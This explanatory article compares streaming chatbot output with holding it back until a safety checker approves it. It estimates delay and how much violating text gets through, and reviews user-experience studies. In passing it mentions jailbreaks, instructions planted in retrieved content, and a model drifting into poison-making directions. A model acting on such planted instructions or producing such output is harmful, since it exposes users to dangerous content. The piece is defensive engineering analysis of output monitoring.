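# Holding back a chatbot's output until it is checked, or streaming it at once

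## How an answer reaches the screen and where it can be checked

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Many companies that operate a chatbot also run a second automatic system that looks for text that breaks their policies, such as somebody's private data or instructions for making a weapon. Vendors call these systems guardrails, filters, classifiers, monitors or moderators, all here called *checkers*.

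A long answer takes the model several seconds to write, so the operator has to decide what the user sees in the meantime. Streaming means sending the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. This makes a chatbot feel quick, but the checker may flag a sentence the user has already read. Holding text back until it passes the check prevents that, but it makes all users wait, including those whose answers contain nothing objectionable.

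### From prompt to screen

Models read and write text in tokens, each of which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The way text is split into tokens varies by language and by model.

When a request arrives, the model first reads the prompt, which consists of the user's question, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. It can process all of these tokens in parallel. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how long reading takes by sending very long prompts to several 2026 models with their reasoning switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took about 1.3 seconds to begin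 answering a prompt of 50,000 tokens and about 17 seconds for one of 850,000. Across the four models in Epoch AI's main comparison, adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt increased the wait by between 0.07 and 0.22 seconds. Chat questions are usually far shorter than these prompts, so reading adds little delay in ordinary conversation.

The server doesn't have to send tokens as the model generates them. When another company's software calls OpenAI's models through the API (the programming interface for developers), OpenAI by default generates the entire output before returning it in a single reply. If the developer turns on streaming, the app instead receives a series of small messages over a connection that stays open, using a web standard called server-sent events. Each text message carries only the new text, which the app adds to what is already on the screen. In OpenAI's own example,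 a joke arrives one word at a time, as "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust", "atoms". Other messages report that the answer is complete or that an error has occurred. The server can't recall a message it has sent. It can stop sending and notify the app of a problem, but only the app can change or remove text already on the screen.

Two measurements describe how this feels to the user. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, proposes definitions for both. Time to first token is the wait between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It includes network travel, queueing and the reading of the prompt. Writing speed is the pace after that, which Gaikwad expresses as an average time per token:

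time per output token = (total time − time to first token) ÷ (number of tokens − 1)

The formula subtracts one token because the time to first token already covers the first one. At 50 milliseconds per token, a model writes 20 tokens a second, or about 900 English words a minute. Without streaming, all the tokens arrive together, so the time to first token equals the total time.

Many recent models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and the user has to wait for all of it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis therefore reports a "time to first answer token". Its *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this wait runs from 3.07 seconds at the lowest effort setting to 200.35 seconds at the highest for the OpenAI model, which was released in September 2026 and has since been replaced by a newer version. The model's writing speed stays between 45 and 49 tokens a second across settings. Artificial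 Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Anthropic's model, at maximum effort, starts its answer after 231.55 seconds and then writes 103 tokens a second.

At Astra's default setting, the answer begins after 5.9 seconds. The model then needs nearly nine more seconds to write a 300-word answer, which is about 400 tokens. Streaming lets the user read during those nine seconds but doesn't shorten the initial wait.

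### Five places for a check

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how toxic a certain pesticide is, and several paragraphs in, the answer turns into directions for making the poison. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), a technical report on a checker for model output, uses this example to illustrate how a harmless question can lead to a harmful answer. A checker could examine the answer at five points before it reaches the screen.

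The earliest place to check is the prompt. OpenAI's Guardrails, a software library that developers can wrap around their calls to a model, divides checks into three stages. The "preflight" stage runs before the model starts and can, for instance, mask personal data. The "input" stage runs in parallel with the model and looks for problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The "output" stage examines what the model has written. Model providers also check prompts themselves. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes sorting requests to GPT-5 by risk; a customer organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email. The pesticide question would presumably pass all these checks, as it should, because there is nothing wrong with it.

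A checker can also work inside the model. As the model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far, and the checker can read those instead of the words. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names ShieldHead, DSA and Kelp among the recent systems that work this way. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model over the internet cannot use it.

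The answer can next be checked on the provider's server, before it is sent. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that gives developers access to many companies' models, does this by default. Its standard mode collects one or more pieces of the answer and applies the customer's policies to them before sending anything back, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026).

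Many chatbots belong to companies that rent their model, and the text usually passes through the developer's own server before it reaches the user. This server is the fourth place where an answer can be checked. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, offers a toolkit for this called NeMo Guardrails, which it describes in *Stream Smarter and Safer*. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API or a filter the developer builds, and adds that developers can request moderation scores together with the answer. A reply in *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says the scores are meant to help developers decide whether to show the generated text. OpenAI delivers the scores only once the full output exists, so a developer who relies on them but forwards every token immediately will have shown the whole answer before the first score arrives.

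The app on the user's screen is the last stage. It can refuse to display text, or cover and remove text it has already displayed, which is known as withdrawal. When a checker in NVIDIA's toolkit flags text that is already streaming, the toolkit puts an error message into the stream, and the calling application must handle whatever the user has already received.

A check's position also determines which wait it lengthens. Gaikwad counts input filtering toward the time to first token and output filtering toward the total time. When an operator holds back the complete answer, the two waits are the same, and the user experiences both kinds of filtering as one long pause at the start.

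### Why checking the prompt is not enough

Checking the prompt and training the model to refuse bad requests are not enough to make unchecked streaming safe. Lenin and colleagues give several reasons. A conversation can escalate so slowly that no single message looks alarming, a role-play can drift, and certain jailbreaks only take shape once the model has begun to answer. The prompt may also contain text the user never wrote, such as web pages, documents or the output of other software, any of which can carry a planted instruction. In the pesticide case, a model with safety training still goes wrong on an innocent question. These examples come from people who build output checkers, and they don't show how often such failures happen. But even if the failures are rare, a prompt check can't catch errors in an answer that hasn't been written yet.

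A harmful prompt can also get a harmless answer. A chatbot asked for arson techniques may refuse, or may explain how investigators determine what caused a fire. A system that judged the answer by its prompt would block both responses. Lenin and colleagues therefore label the answers in their training data by content alone.

### Why half an answer is harder to judge than a whole one

The operator needs a checker that reads the output, and if any text is to appear before the model has finished, the checker has to judge an unfinished answer. This is hard because openings are ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. The subject matter helps little, since harmful and harmless answers about weapons, drugs or malware share most of their vocabulary. A nurse may need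 to know overdose thresholds, and a security engineer has to understand an attack to patch against it. Dangerous answers differ from harmless ones in how specific and usable they are, which may only become clear after several sentences. Even an opening refusal doesn't show that the answer is safe, because a model can decline politely and then explain how the thing is generally done.

A checker that reads complete answers can err by flagging text that breaks no policy or by missing a violation. Lenin and colleagues point out that streaming adds two more errors. The checker may flag the opening of an answer that would have stayed harmless, cutting it off partway. Or it may correctly flag an unsafe answer only after the user has seen the unsafe part, which an ordinary accuracy score still counts as a success.

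Checking an answer before it is complete is difficult partly because of how developers build checkers. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists several well-known ones, including LlamaGuard and WildGuard, that classify only finished answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that checkers trained on complete answers perform worse on incomplete ones because of the mismatch between training and use. Yu and colleagues argue that ruling on every token is also a problem, because single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable decision. OpenAI tells developers that partial answers "may be more difficult to evaluate". How much accuracy is lost, and how much of it purpose-built checkers recover, depends on the checker.

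### Four ways of releasing text

Under a *full hold*, the user sees nothing until the model has written the whole answer and the checker has passed it. No flagged text reaches the screen, but this method has the longest wait.

*Chunked release* divides the answer into pieces, perhaps a sentence or a couple of hundred tokens each, and shows each piece once it passes the check. The first words appear much sooner than when the whole answer is held back, but the checker has to assess each piece without access to the text that follows.

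A *stream-first* system shows text as the model writes it, while a checker runs in parallel and stops the stream if it finds a violation. The checker adds no wait, but some violating text can reach the screen before the stream stops. This text, called the exposure, stays there unless the app withdraws it.

*Pause on suspicion* also streams normally while a fast first check runs in the background. The display pauses for a closer check only if the first one raises an alarm. If false alarms are rare, most users never see a pause.

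NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* explains that a single setting in the company's toolkit determines whether the user receives a piece of text before or after the checker has examined it.

*Streaming vs Blocking*, a page in the documentation for OpenAI's Guardrails library, describes two modes at opposite extremes. The default mode holds back all output until every check has finished, and OpenAI recommends it for "high-assurance, compliance-critical scenarios". The streaming mode still runs the checks on the prompt first, but then sends the model's text straight to the user while the output checks run in parallel. OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger" and recommends this mode for low-risk applications where speed matters.

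Holding back the full answer, as OpenAI's default mode does, guarantees only that the answer is checked before the user reads it, which is less than the "complete safety" OpenAI claims. If the checker misses a violation, the user still sees it, a few seconds later than otherwise. OpenAI also doesn't specify how long "briefly" is. At the 46 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra's default setting, about 35 more words appear on the screen for every second the checker lags behind the model.

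## How much delay and exposure each way of releasing text produces

Five quantities are enough for a good estimate of delay and exposure. The start-up time *t* is the time to first token. The writing speed *g* is the number of tokens the model produces per second after that. *L* is the length of the answer in tokens, and *c* is the number of tokens in a chunk. The check time *k* runs from when the checker receives a piece of text to when its verdict comes back.

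Suppose a chatbot starts writing after 0.5 seconds, produces 80 tokens a second and gives an answer of 800 tokens, or about 600 words. Its checker needs 0.15 seconds. These round numbers are illustrative, and real systems differ on all of them. If the answer isn't checked, the first word appears after 0.5 seconds and the last after 10.5 seconds.

### When the first words appear

Under a full hold, the model has to write all *L* tokens, which takes *L/g* seconds, and then the checker needs another *k*:

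first display under full hold = t + L/g + k = 0.5 + 10 + 0.15 = 10.65 seconds

With chunked release, the user only has to wait for the first chunk:

first display under chunked release = t + c/g + k

Chunks of 200 tokens give 0.5 + 2.5 + 0.15 = 3.15 seconds, and chunks of 50 give about 1.3 seconds. (The first token has already arrived at time *t*, so strictly the model has one token fewer left to write. At this speed the difference is about a hundredth of a second, and the formulas ignore it.)

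When the whole answer is held back, nearly all of the delay is the time the model takes to write it. Doubling the checker's speed would save the user less than a tenth of a second, whereas switching to 200-token chunks saves 7.5 seconds. The saving is (L − c)/g, so it grows with the answer's length. A 100-token answer never fills a 200-token chunk, so the user sees it after 1.9 seconds either way.

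This answer needs 16 checks with chunks of 50, against four with chunks of 200. The 16 checks don't add 16 waits of 0.15 seconds, because the model keeps writing while the checker reads. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Predict, Don't React* about what they call a buffered setup, in which the two stages overlap and the delay is less than their sum. Chunking shows the start of the answer earlier than a full hold does. As long as each check finishes before the next chunk is complete, the last chunk appears at t + L/g + k, or 10.65 seconds, which is also when a full hold would show the whole answer.

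The model takes the same time to start answering whichever method the operator picks, so the choice matters less when that time is long. Artificial Analysis measured 36.7 seconds before GPT-6 Astra's first answer token at the "high" effort setting. Holding back an 800-token answer at the example's speed would lengthen the wait to about 47 seconds. At maximum effort, the model takes 200 seconds to start, and holding back the same answer would add only 5 percent.

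### How much violating text gets out

A stream-first system shows its first word at time *t*, as if there were no checker. Suppose the violation starts with the first token of a chunk. The checker can't begin until the chunk is complete, and by then all *c* tokens are on the screen. While it works, the model writes another *g·k* tokens:

exposure under stream-first ≈ c + g·k = 200 + 12 = 212 tokens

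With 200-token chunks, a violation that starts at the beginning of a chunk exposes about 212 tokens, or roughly 160 words, the length of a long paragraph. With 50-token chunks, it exposes 62 tokens. A violation that starts halfway through a 200-token chunk exposes about 112 tokens.

These figures assume that the checker recognises the violation in the chunk where it starts. If a dangerous instruction starts in the last ten tokens of a chunk, those tokens may look harmless, and the checker then can't flag the violation until it reads the next chunk. The exposure is then 10 + 200 + 12 = 222 tokens. Chunked release also exposes the first ten tokens, because they went out with the previous chunk, though the user never sees the chunk that the checker flags. Only a full hold keeps back every token of a flagged answer.

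| Method | First text (s) | Last text (s) | Violating tokens shown, if the violation starts with a chunk and the checker flags that chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hold | 10.65 | 10.65 | 0 |
| Chunked release, 200 tokens | 3.15 | 10.65 | 0 |
| Chunked release, 50 tokens | 1.28 | 10.65 | 0 |
| Stream-first, 200 tokens | 0.5 | 10.5 | 212 |
| Stream-first, 50 tokens | 0.5 | 10.5 | 62 |

Pause on suspicion has no single row, because its delay depends on how often the first check raises an alarm.

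NVIDIA's example configuration uses chunks of 200 tokens and stream-first display, which shows text before checking it. The company writes that checking chunk by chunk "ensures partial outputs don't expose unsafe content", but this configuration can expose it.

The smallest possible chunk is a single token. Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a family of checkers that give a new verdict after every token, and worked out the exposure from a ratio, ρ, of the check time to the time the model needs per token. The number of extra tokens that slip out while the checker decides is

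extra tokens = max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ρ⌉ means ρ rounded up. If ρ is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token is due and nothing more gets out. In the worked example the model needs 12.5 milliseconds per token and the checker 150, so ρ is 12 and 11 extra tokens escape. The simpler product *g·k* gives 12, because it counts the token that falls due at the very moment the verdict arrives.

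A check time of 150 milliseconds is slow for these checkers. On NVIDIA H100 chips, Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per verdict. They paired the checkers with two versions of Meta's Llama 3, which took 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds per token. In every pairing, the ratio of verdict time to token time was below 1, though it reached 0.969 for the largest checker with the faster model. That ratio is an average, so an occasional slow verdict would let a token through before the verdict arrived. The timings also leave out any network trip to a checker on another machine, which *k* has to include in a real product.

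The ratio covers only what happens after the checker has processed enough tokens to flag a problem, so it doesn't count those earlier tokens. Most of StreamGuard's tests also required two unsafe verdicts in a row before an answer counted as unsafe.

### How fast current models write

Eighty tokens a second is a typical speed for a leading model. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed 83 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 79 to 97 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 depending on the effort setting, and 58 for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. Some models were far outside this range, such as Cohere's Command A at 18 and Celeris-1, the fastest on the list, at 1,663.

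The example's start-up time of half a second is less typical. It is near the best on the leaderboard, where Command A+ started after 0.49 seconds. GPT-6.1 Terra took 0.96 seconds with its reasoning switched off. Long prompts increase the delay. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-6.1 Sol, also without reasoning, takes 2.34 seconds to begin answering a prompt of about 50,000 tokens.

Published speeds are not always comparable, because the definition of output speed changes. The October figures measure the speed after the first token, which is what *g* means here. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defined output speed as tokens divided by total request time, including the time to first token. This may partly explain why the company's separate page on GPT-6 Astra lists 46 tokens a second at medium effort, while the October leaderboard lists 58.

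The next table puts measured writing speeds into the formulas and keeps the example's other values, with chunks of 200 tokens.

| Model | Tokens per second | Full hold (s) | Chunked release, first text (s) | Stream-first exposure (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 18 | 45.1 | 11.8 | 203 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 32 | 25.7 | 6.9 | 205 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 58 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 209 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 83 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 212 |
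| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 234 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 235 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 449 |

A faster model shortens every wait, but it also writes more while the checker is deciding, so streaming first exposes the user to more unchecked text. At the speed of Celeris-1, a full hold shows the complete answer after about a second, so there is little reason to accept that exposure. Even StreamGuard's checkers would fall behind such a model. By StreamGuard's own formula, 3 to 15 extra tokens would reach the user during each check.

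A developer can shorten the full hold without changing the checker by paying for faster generation. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic's new models write up to 30 percent faster than the previous versions, and that a "Fast mode" makes them up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token. If the example's model became 2.5 times as fast, the full hold would fall from 10.65 to 4.65 seconds.

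### The model outruns the reader

People read much more slowly than models write. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, below the 300 that psychologists had long quoted. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. Children, older adults and people reading English as a second language read more slowly.

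At three quarters of a word per token, a reading speed of 238 words a minute is about 5.3 tokens a second. The model in the example generates text 15 times as fast. When it finishes the answer after 10.5 seconds, someone who started reading when the first word appeared has read about 40 words and needs more than two minutes for the rest.

With chunked release, only the first check causes a visible wait. The first 200-token chunk appears after 3.15 seconds and takes an average reader 38 seconds to read. The second chunk appears 2.5 seconds after the first, so it is ready 35 seconds before the reader needs it. Even 50-token chunks take more than nine seconds to read, while a new one arrives every 0.6 seconds. The reader falls further behind with each chunk, so a single later check that took several seconds longer than usual would go unnoticed.

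Engineers who design systems for serving language models describe the user's experience in the same way. *Andes* (2024) divides it into a waiting phase before the first token and a consumption phase after it. In the second phase, the service feels sluggish if text arrives more slowly than the user reads, but delivering text faster than the user reads does not improve the experience. *TokenFlow* (2025) models a user who starts reading at the first token and continues at a fixed pace. Text that has arrived but is still unread forms a buffer, and the user notices a stall only when the buffer is empty. Neither system checks text for safety, but if readers don't benefit from text arriving faster than they read, an operator can use the spare time to run checks.

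### Text received, displayed and read

Because of the gap between writing and reading speed, exposure can also be measured at three points. A token is *received* when it reaches the user's device, *displayed* when the app shows it on the screen, and *read* when the user gets to it. The 212 tokens in the stream-first example have been received, and also displayed if the app shows text on arrival, but the user has usually read far fewer.

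Suppose the violation starts at the very beginning of the answer. The stream stops at 3.15 seconds, when the user has been reading for 2.65 seconds and has covered about 14 of the 212 tokens. If the violation starts later, the user may not have reached it at all. Write *r* for reading speed and *p* for the number of tokens before the violation. A steady reader gets there at t + p/r, and the stream stops no later than t + (p + c)/g + k, provided the checker flags the chunk in which the violation starts. The stop comes first if

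p > (c/g + k) ÷ (1/r − 1/g)

which is about 15 tokens with the example's numbers. So if the violation begins after the first dozen words or so, a steady reader hasn't seen any of it when the checker stops the stream. But the text stays on the screen, and the user will come to it later unless the app withdraws it. If the violation begins 200 tokens into the answer, that happens about half a minute after the stop.

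An app can also use the gap by displaying text more slowly than it arrives. *Eloquent* (2024) mentions that *Andes* and Google's chatbot Bard buffered text on the user's side and released it at human reading speed. They did this for smoothness, but in the stream-first example such an app would have displayed only 14 of the 212 tokens it had received when the error message arrived, and it could discard the rest. The drawback is that the full answer takes two and a half minutes to appear, although the device has all of it by the eleventh second.

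None of this helps against somebody who wants the violating text. A program can process text as it arrives, so a script that saves each answer to a file has all 212 tokens on disk when the stop comes, and a program that acts on each line may already have acted. A person can quickly copy the text on the screen, including paragraphs they haven't read. If the app displays text on arrival, they can copy everything received. Displaying it more slowly adds little protection, since a technically able user can inspect what the server has sent to the browser.

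Whether to count the tokens read or the tokens received depends on the harm. If a passage might distress an unsuspecting reader, the tokens read are a fair measure, and withdrawing the passage quickly prevents most of the damage. For weapon instructions or somebody's private data, the operator should count the tokens received. By that measure, holding text back works only if it happens on a server. If an app receives the whole answer and hides it until the check is complete, all 800 tokens are already on the user's device.

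### When the slack runs out

The comfortable picture of checks that cost no waiting depends on a fast checker, a fast model and a patient reader.

A single checker can keep up only if it finishes each chunk before the next one is complete, so *k* must be smaller than *c/g*. Chunks of 200 tokens allow 2.5 seconds per check, chunks of 50 allow 0.6, and chunks of 10 allow 0.125, which is less than the 0.15 the example's checker needs. With 10-token chunks, the first would still appear quickly, after 0.78 seconds, but later ones would queue up and the answer would end two seconds late. If the same checker had to check each token separately, the last word would appear after two minutes. Kavumba and colleagues say that when the checker is slower than the model, text comes out at roughly the checker's rate. For token-by-token checking, that is 6.7 tokens a second, or 300 words a minute. An average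 reader might not mind, but anyone who wanted to jump to the end would have to wait.

In a stream-first system, a queue increases exposure instead of delay. If chunks are 50 tokens long and the checker needs a second for each, a violation at the start of the first chunk exposes 130 tokens, made up of the 50 in the chunk and the 80 released during the check. The checker falls further behind with every chunk, so exposure grows by 30 tokens with each later chunk, and a violation at the start of the fifth exposes 250. The operator can prevent this by running two checks at once, which takes more computing power.

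When a model writes slowly, readers have less unread text to occupy them during a check, even if the checker is fast. The larger Llama 3 model in Kavumba and colleagues' test wrote about 10 tokens a second on two H100 chips, less than twice the average reading speed. A 200-token chunk would take 20 seconds to write, so readers would wait at least that long for the first text. Brysbaert cites an older estimate by the reading researcher Ronald Carver that people skim at about 450 words a minute, which is also 10 tokens a second. A skimmer would read as fast as this model writes and have no unread text left during a delay. Carver put scanning, or looking for particular words, at 650 words a minute. Someone scanning would finish each chunk about six seconds before the model had written the next.

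At 80 tokens a second, text appears far faster than a reader can scan it line by line. But a reader who wants only the final recommendation, or the block of code at the bottom, may skip ahead and watch the newest text as it appears. Under stream-first, that reader could read the start of a violation before the checker has received the chunk. Chunked release gains them little over a full hold, because the last chunk appears after 10.65 seconds under both.

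## What waiting costs the person reading

In the worked example, a full hold lengthens the wait from half a second to more than ten seconds, and then 600 words appear at once. Researchers have tested the effects of wait time and of how the text appears separately, and some of their results contradict the usual belief that faster is better.

### The limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

Interface designers have worked with three response-time limits for decades. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within a second keeps the user's train of thought going, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats the longer two as approximate regions rather than exact cut-offs.

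The shortest limit preserves the illusion that the user is directly handling something on the screen, as when dragging or scrolling. The one-second limit reflects how long elementary mental operations take, as Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman explain in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025). The ten-second limit concerns attention. Robert Miller, whose 1968 paper is a founding text of this research, analysed dialogue and suggested that a pause of around four seconds can break the continuity of a conversation. None of this early work involved a machine that replies with several paragraphs.

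Later studies of web users found less tolerance for waiting. People using a search engine notice an extra second and prefer the faster results page even when the content is identical. *Counting the Wait* (Tan and Nov, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that people looking up information tolerate about two seconds without feedback, and that many more give up after 10 to 15 seconds. By that standard, holding back the full response in the example already reaches the limit of how long people will wait. But chatbot users may be more patient, because they can't click on another result as web searchers can, and the text they are waiting for takes two and a half minutes to read.

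### A longer wait before the first word

Tan and colleagues tested how people react to such delays in a chatbot. They had 240 American adults use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend who was considering a career change. The software held back the first token of every reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, then streamed the text at 25 tokens a second. During the wait, participants saw only a pulsing cursor.

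Participants gave the lowest ratings to the assistant that answered fastest, after two seconds. On a seven-point scale, they rated its answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 when the answer took nine seconds and 6.11 when it took 20. For usefulness, they rated the two-second answers 6.19 and the nine-second answers 6.44, while the 20-second answers didn't differ significantly from either. The effects were small, with delay accounting for roughly 4 percent of the variation in thoughtfulness ratings and 3 percent in usefulness ratings.

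The delay did not significantly affect trust, the clarity of the answers, or the frustration and effort that participants reported. Participants who waited 20 seconds also sent about as many prompts as those who waited two. About a quarter of the two-second group noticed any delay, compared with two thirds of the nine-second group and four fifths of the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. But one participant in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had dropped, and another put as much as possible into each prompt to avoid sending a second.

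Nine seconds is close to the wait in the worked example when the whole answer is held back, so the result is encouraging for an operator who wants to check the whole answer first. But the researchers paid participants to finish the tasks, and nobody had a deadline or another chatbot to turn to. Each person also experienced only one delay, so the nine-second group couldn't compare it with a faster version.

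People who can compare fast and slow replies seem to prefer fast ones. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested virtual characters that answered after delays of 1.5 to 6.5 seconds. Longer delays went with lower ratings for engagement and competence, less willingness to talk to the character again, and more discomfort. At the end, 31 of the 54 participants favoured the 1.5-second character and 33 disliked the 6.5-second one. These conversations were spoken, and people may find a silence in speech harder to tolerate than a wait for text.

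The user's age and the purpose of the chat may also matter. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* tested a companionship chatbot with 160 Taiwanese participants, comparing replies after about three seconds with replies after 10 to 60 seconds. Younger adults preferred the fast replies, but older adults preferred the slow ones, which the study links to a more comfortable conversational pace. People may be happier to wait when they want company than when they want a recipe.

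### Text that unfolds and text that appears at once

The documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, states that streaming can "greatly enhance user experiences". Its two demonstrations show that streaming shortens the wait for the first word, but they don't measure how the shorter wait affects users.

A programming error produced some of the best evidence on display style. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to repeated questions to save money. A random draw then decided whether a visitor got a fresh answer, streamed as the model wrote it, or a stored one from the same model. The programmers meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but the error shortened the pauses. A typical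 stored answer filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a typical fresh one.

Excluding ties, the instant answers won 22 percent of 474 votes against a streamed answer. Chen and colleagues also identified 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. These texts won 57 percent of their votes when streamed and 29 percent when shown all at once. Voters explained their choices by the content, calling the instant answers less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect. Instant answers also got fewer thumbs-up when both answers on the screen were instant, but the gap was smaller, so the contrast with a streaming answer beside them explains only part of the effect.

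The designers of compar:IA had expected faster answers to have an advantage. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the opposite result. People may give credit for work they can see, or they may find text that appears gradually easier to follow. The votes can't show which explanation is right. They also come from an unusual set of questions, since the site could reuse an answer only if someone had already asked the same question. Ten questions, many of them short, account for 62 percent of the answers in the experiment.

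Zhou and colleagues found much smaller effects when they set the display speed themselves. Their 297 participants imagined they were writing a story or a business text and asked an AI to continue it. The prepared continuations appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute in backwards or random order. The table gives average ratings for the three speeds in normal word order, on a scale from −2 to 2.

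| Participants' rating | 160 words a minute | 600 words a minute | 6,000 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable to read | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Interacts like a human | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Trustworthy | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The middle speed, about two and a half times Brysbaert's average for silent reading, scored highest of the three for comfort and quality. Differences between the three speeds in trust and willingness to use the tool were not statistically significant. Across all five displays, presentation style accounted for 19 percent of the variation in comfort but only 2 percent of the variation in perceived quality. The effect on compar:IA may look much larger because a vote turns even a slight preference into a win or a loss.

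Neither study measured comprehension, which is distinct from perceived quality. Zhou and colleagues summarise an older experiment with computer terminals that did. Readers understood more at 30 characters a second, or about 300 words a minute, than at 15 or 960 characters a second. They understood about as much at 120, so displaying text somewhat faster than people read does not seem to reduce comprehension.

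A full hold delivers text all at once, which compar:IA's voters disliked, and does so after a much longer wait. Neither experiment covers that combination. An operator can avoid it by holding the answer until the checker has passed it and then revealing it at a readable pace. The user would then see a pause followed by streaming text, much as Tan and colleagues' nine-second group did.

Releasing text in chunks is a middle option between streaming it smoothly and showing it all at once. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Fei Jin and Shuying Gong in which people accepted AI answers more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line. The advantage of word-by-word display was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

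### Whether people ask another question

Ratings and votes come from people who stayed long enough to give them. To find out whether waiting drives users away, Chen and colleagues used day-to-day differences in how busy a model provider's servers were, which slow answers for reasons unrelated to the question. They analysed 324,029 compar:IA conversations, in which the median answer took 20 seconds to complete. When the wait doubled, the share of visitors who asked a follow-up question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1 percent. Slower answers did not receive detectably better or worse votes.

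Most of the drop in follow-ups came from very long waits. Chen and colleagues sorted the conversations into ten groups by how slow the answers were for their length and model. The follow-up rate was almost the same in the eight fastest groups, whose median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. The rate in the slowest group, whose median wait was 111 seconds, was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest.

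In 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, the median reply took only six seconds. Slower replies again made users less likely to continue, but here most of the drop came among the fastest replies. Users were 1.4 points less likely to send another message after a reply in the second-fastest tenth than after one in the fastest, and 2.2 points less likely after one in the slowest. The evidence for newer models is weaker, because the estimate based on busy servers was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-4 and its successors.

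These figures measure the time until an answer is complete, whereas a full hold mainly delays the beginning, so an operator can't use them to estimate how a full hold would affect readers. An operator can also learn little from them about people who give up during the wait, because compar:IA's public data contain only completed answers. A user who doesn't ask another question may have stopped because they got what they came for.

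### Delivery compared with the reader's pace

Engineers who build systems for serving language models have tried to measure how users experience streamed text. Their approach amounts to plotting two lines on a graph of tokens against time, one for the text delivered so far and one for the text the user has read. Users can't read text that hasn't arrived, so they have to wait whenever the lines meet.

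*PolyServe* (2025) uses a rule that gives every token a deadline:

deadline for token i = time to first token + i × time per output token

The operator sets both target times on the right. Suppose the answer should start after 0.5 seconds and continue at the average reading speed of 5.3 tokens a second. Token 53 is then due after 10.5 seconds. A full hold shows the whole answer at 10.65 seconds, so the first 53 of its 800 tokens are late. With 200-token chunks, only the first 14 are late.

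Counting late tokens understates the harm of a full hold, making it look almost harmless. A reader who starts ten seconds late also finishes ten seconds late. But the answer takes about 151 seconds to read, so the hold adds only about 7 percent to the total time, all of it at the start.

The scoring method in *TokenFlow* deducts points for the delay before the first token and for later stalls that the reader notices. *Revisiting Service Level Objectives and System Level Metrics* (2024) gives an example of an answer with three long stalls, all of which the reader may miss, while the entire wait for the first token makes the experience worse. By this reasoning, a slow check bothers the user least in the middle of an answer.

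In these models, uneven bursts do no harm as long as the user still has text to read, but an average speed may not show when the user runs out. *PolyServe* points out that a provider can meet a target for average time per token by withholding text and returning it all at once, which may leave the user with a noticeable stall. Checking each token against its own deadline reveals such stalls.

*Andes* paces text on the user's device. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how it also pauses the stream on the server for users who have built up unread text and gives the computing time to others. In tests, this improved the average experience score by up to 4.7 times on the same hardware, or achieved the same score with up to 61 percent less hardware.

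Such scores depend on the timing of tokens and on simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed reading speed. The deadline rule gives a full score to text that appears all at once, as long as it arrives on time, but compar:IA's voters preferred the same words when they appeared gradually. The models are therefore more useful for finding stalls than for predicting how people will judge an answer.

### When the model is already slow

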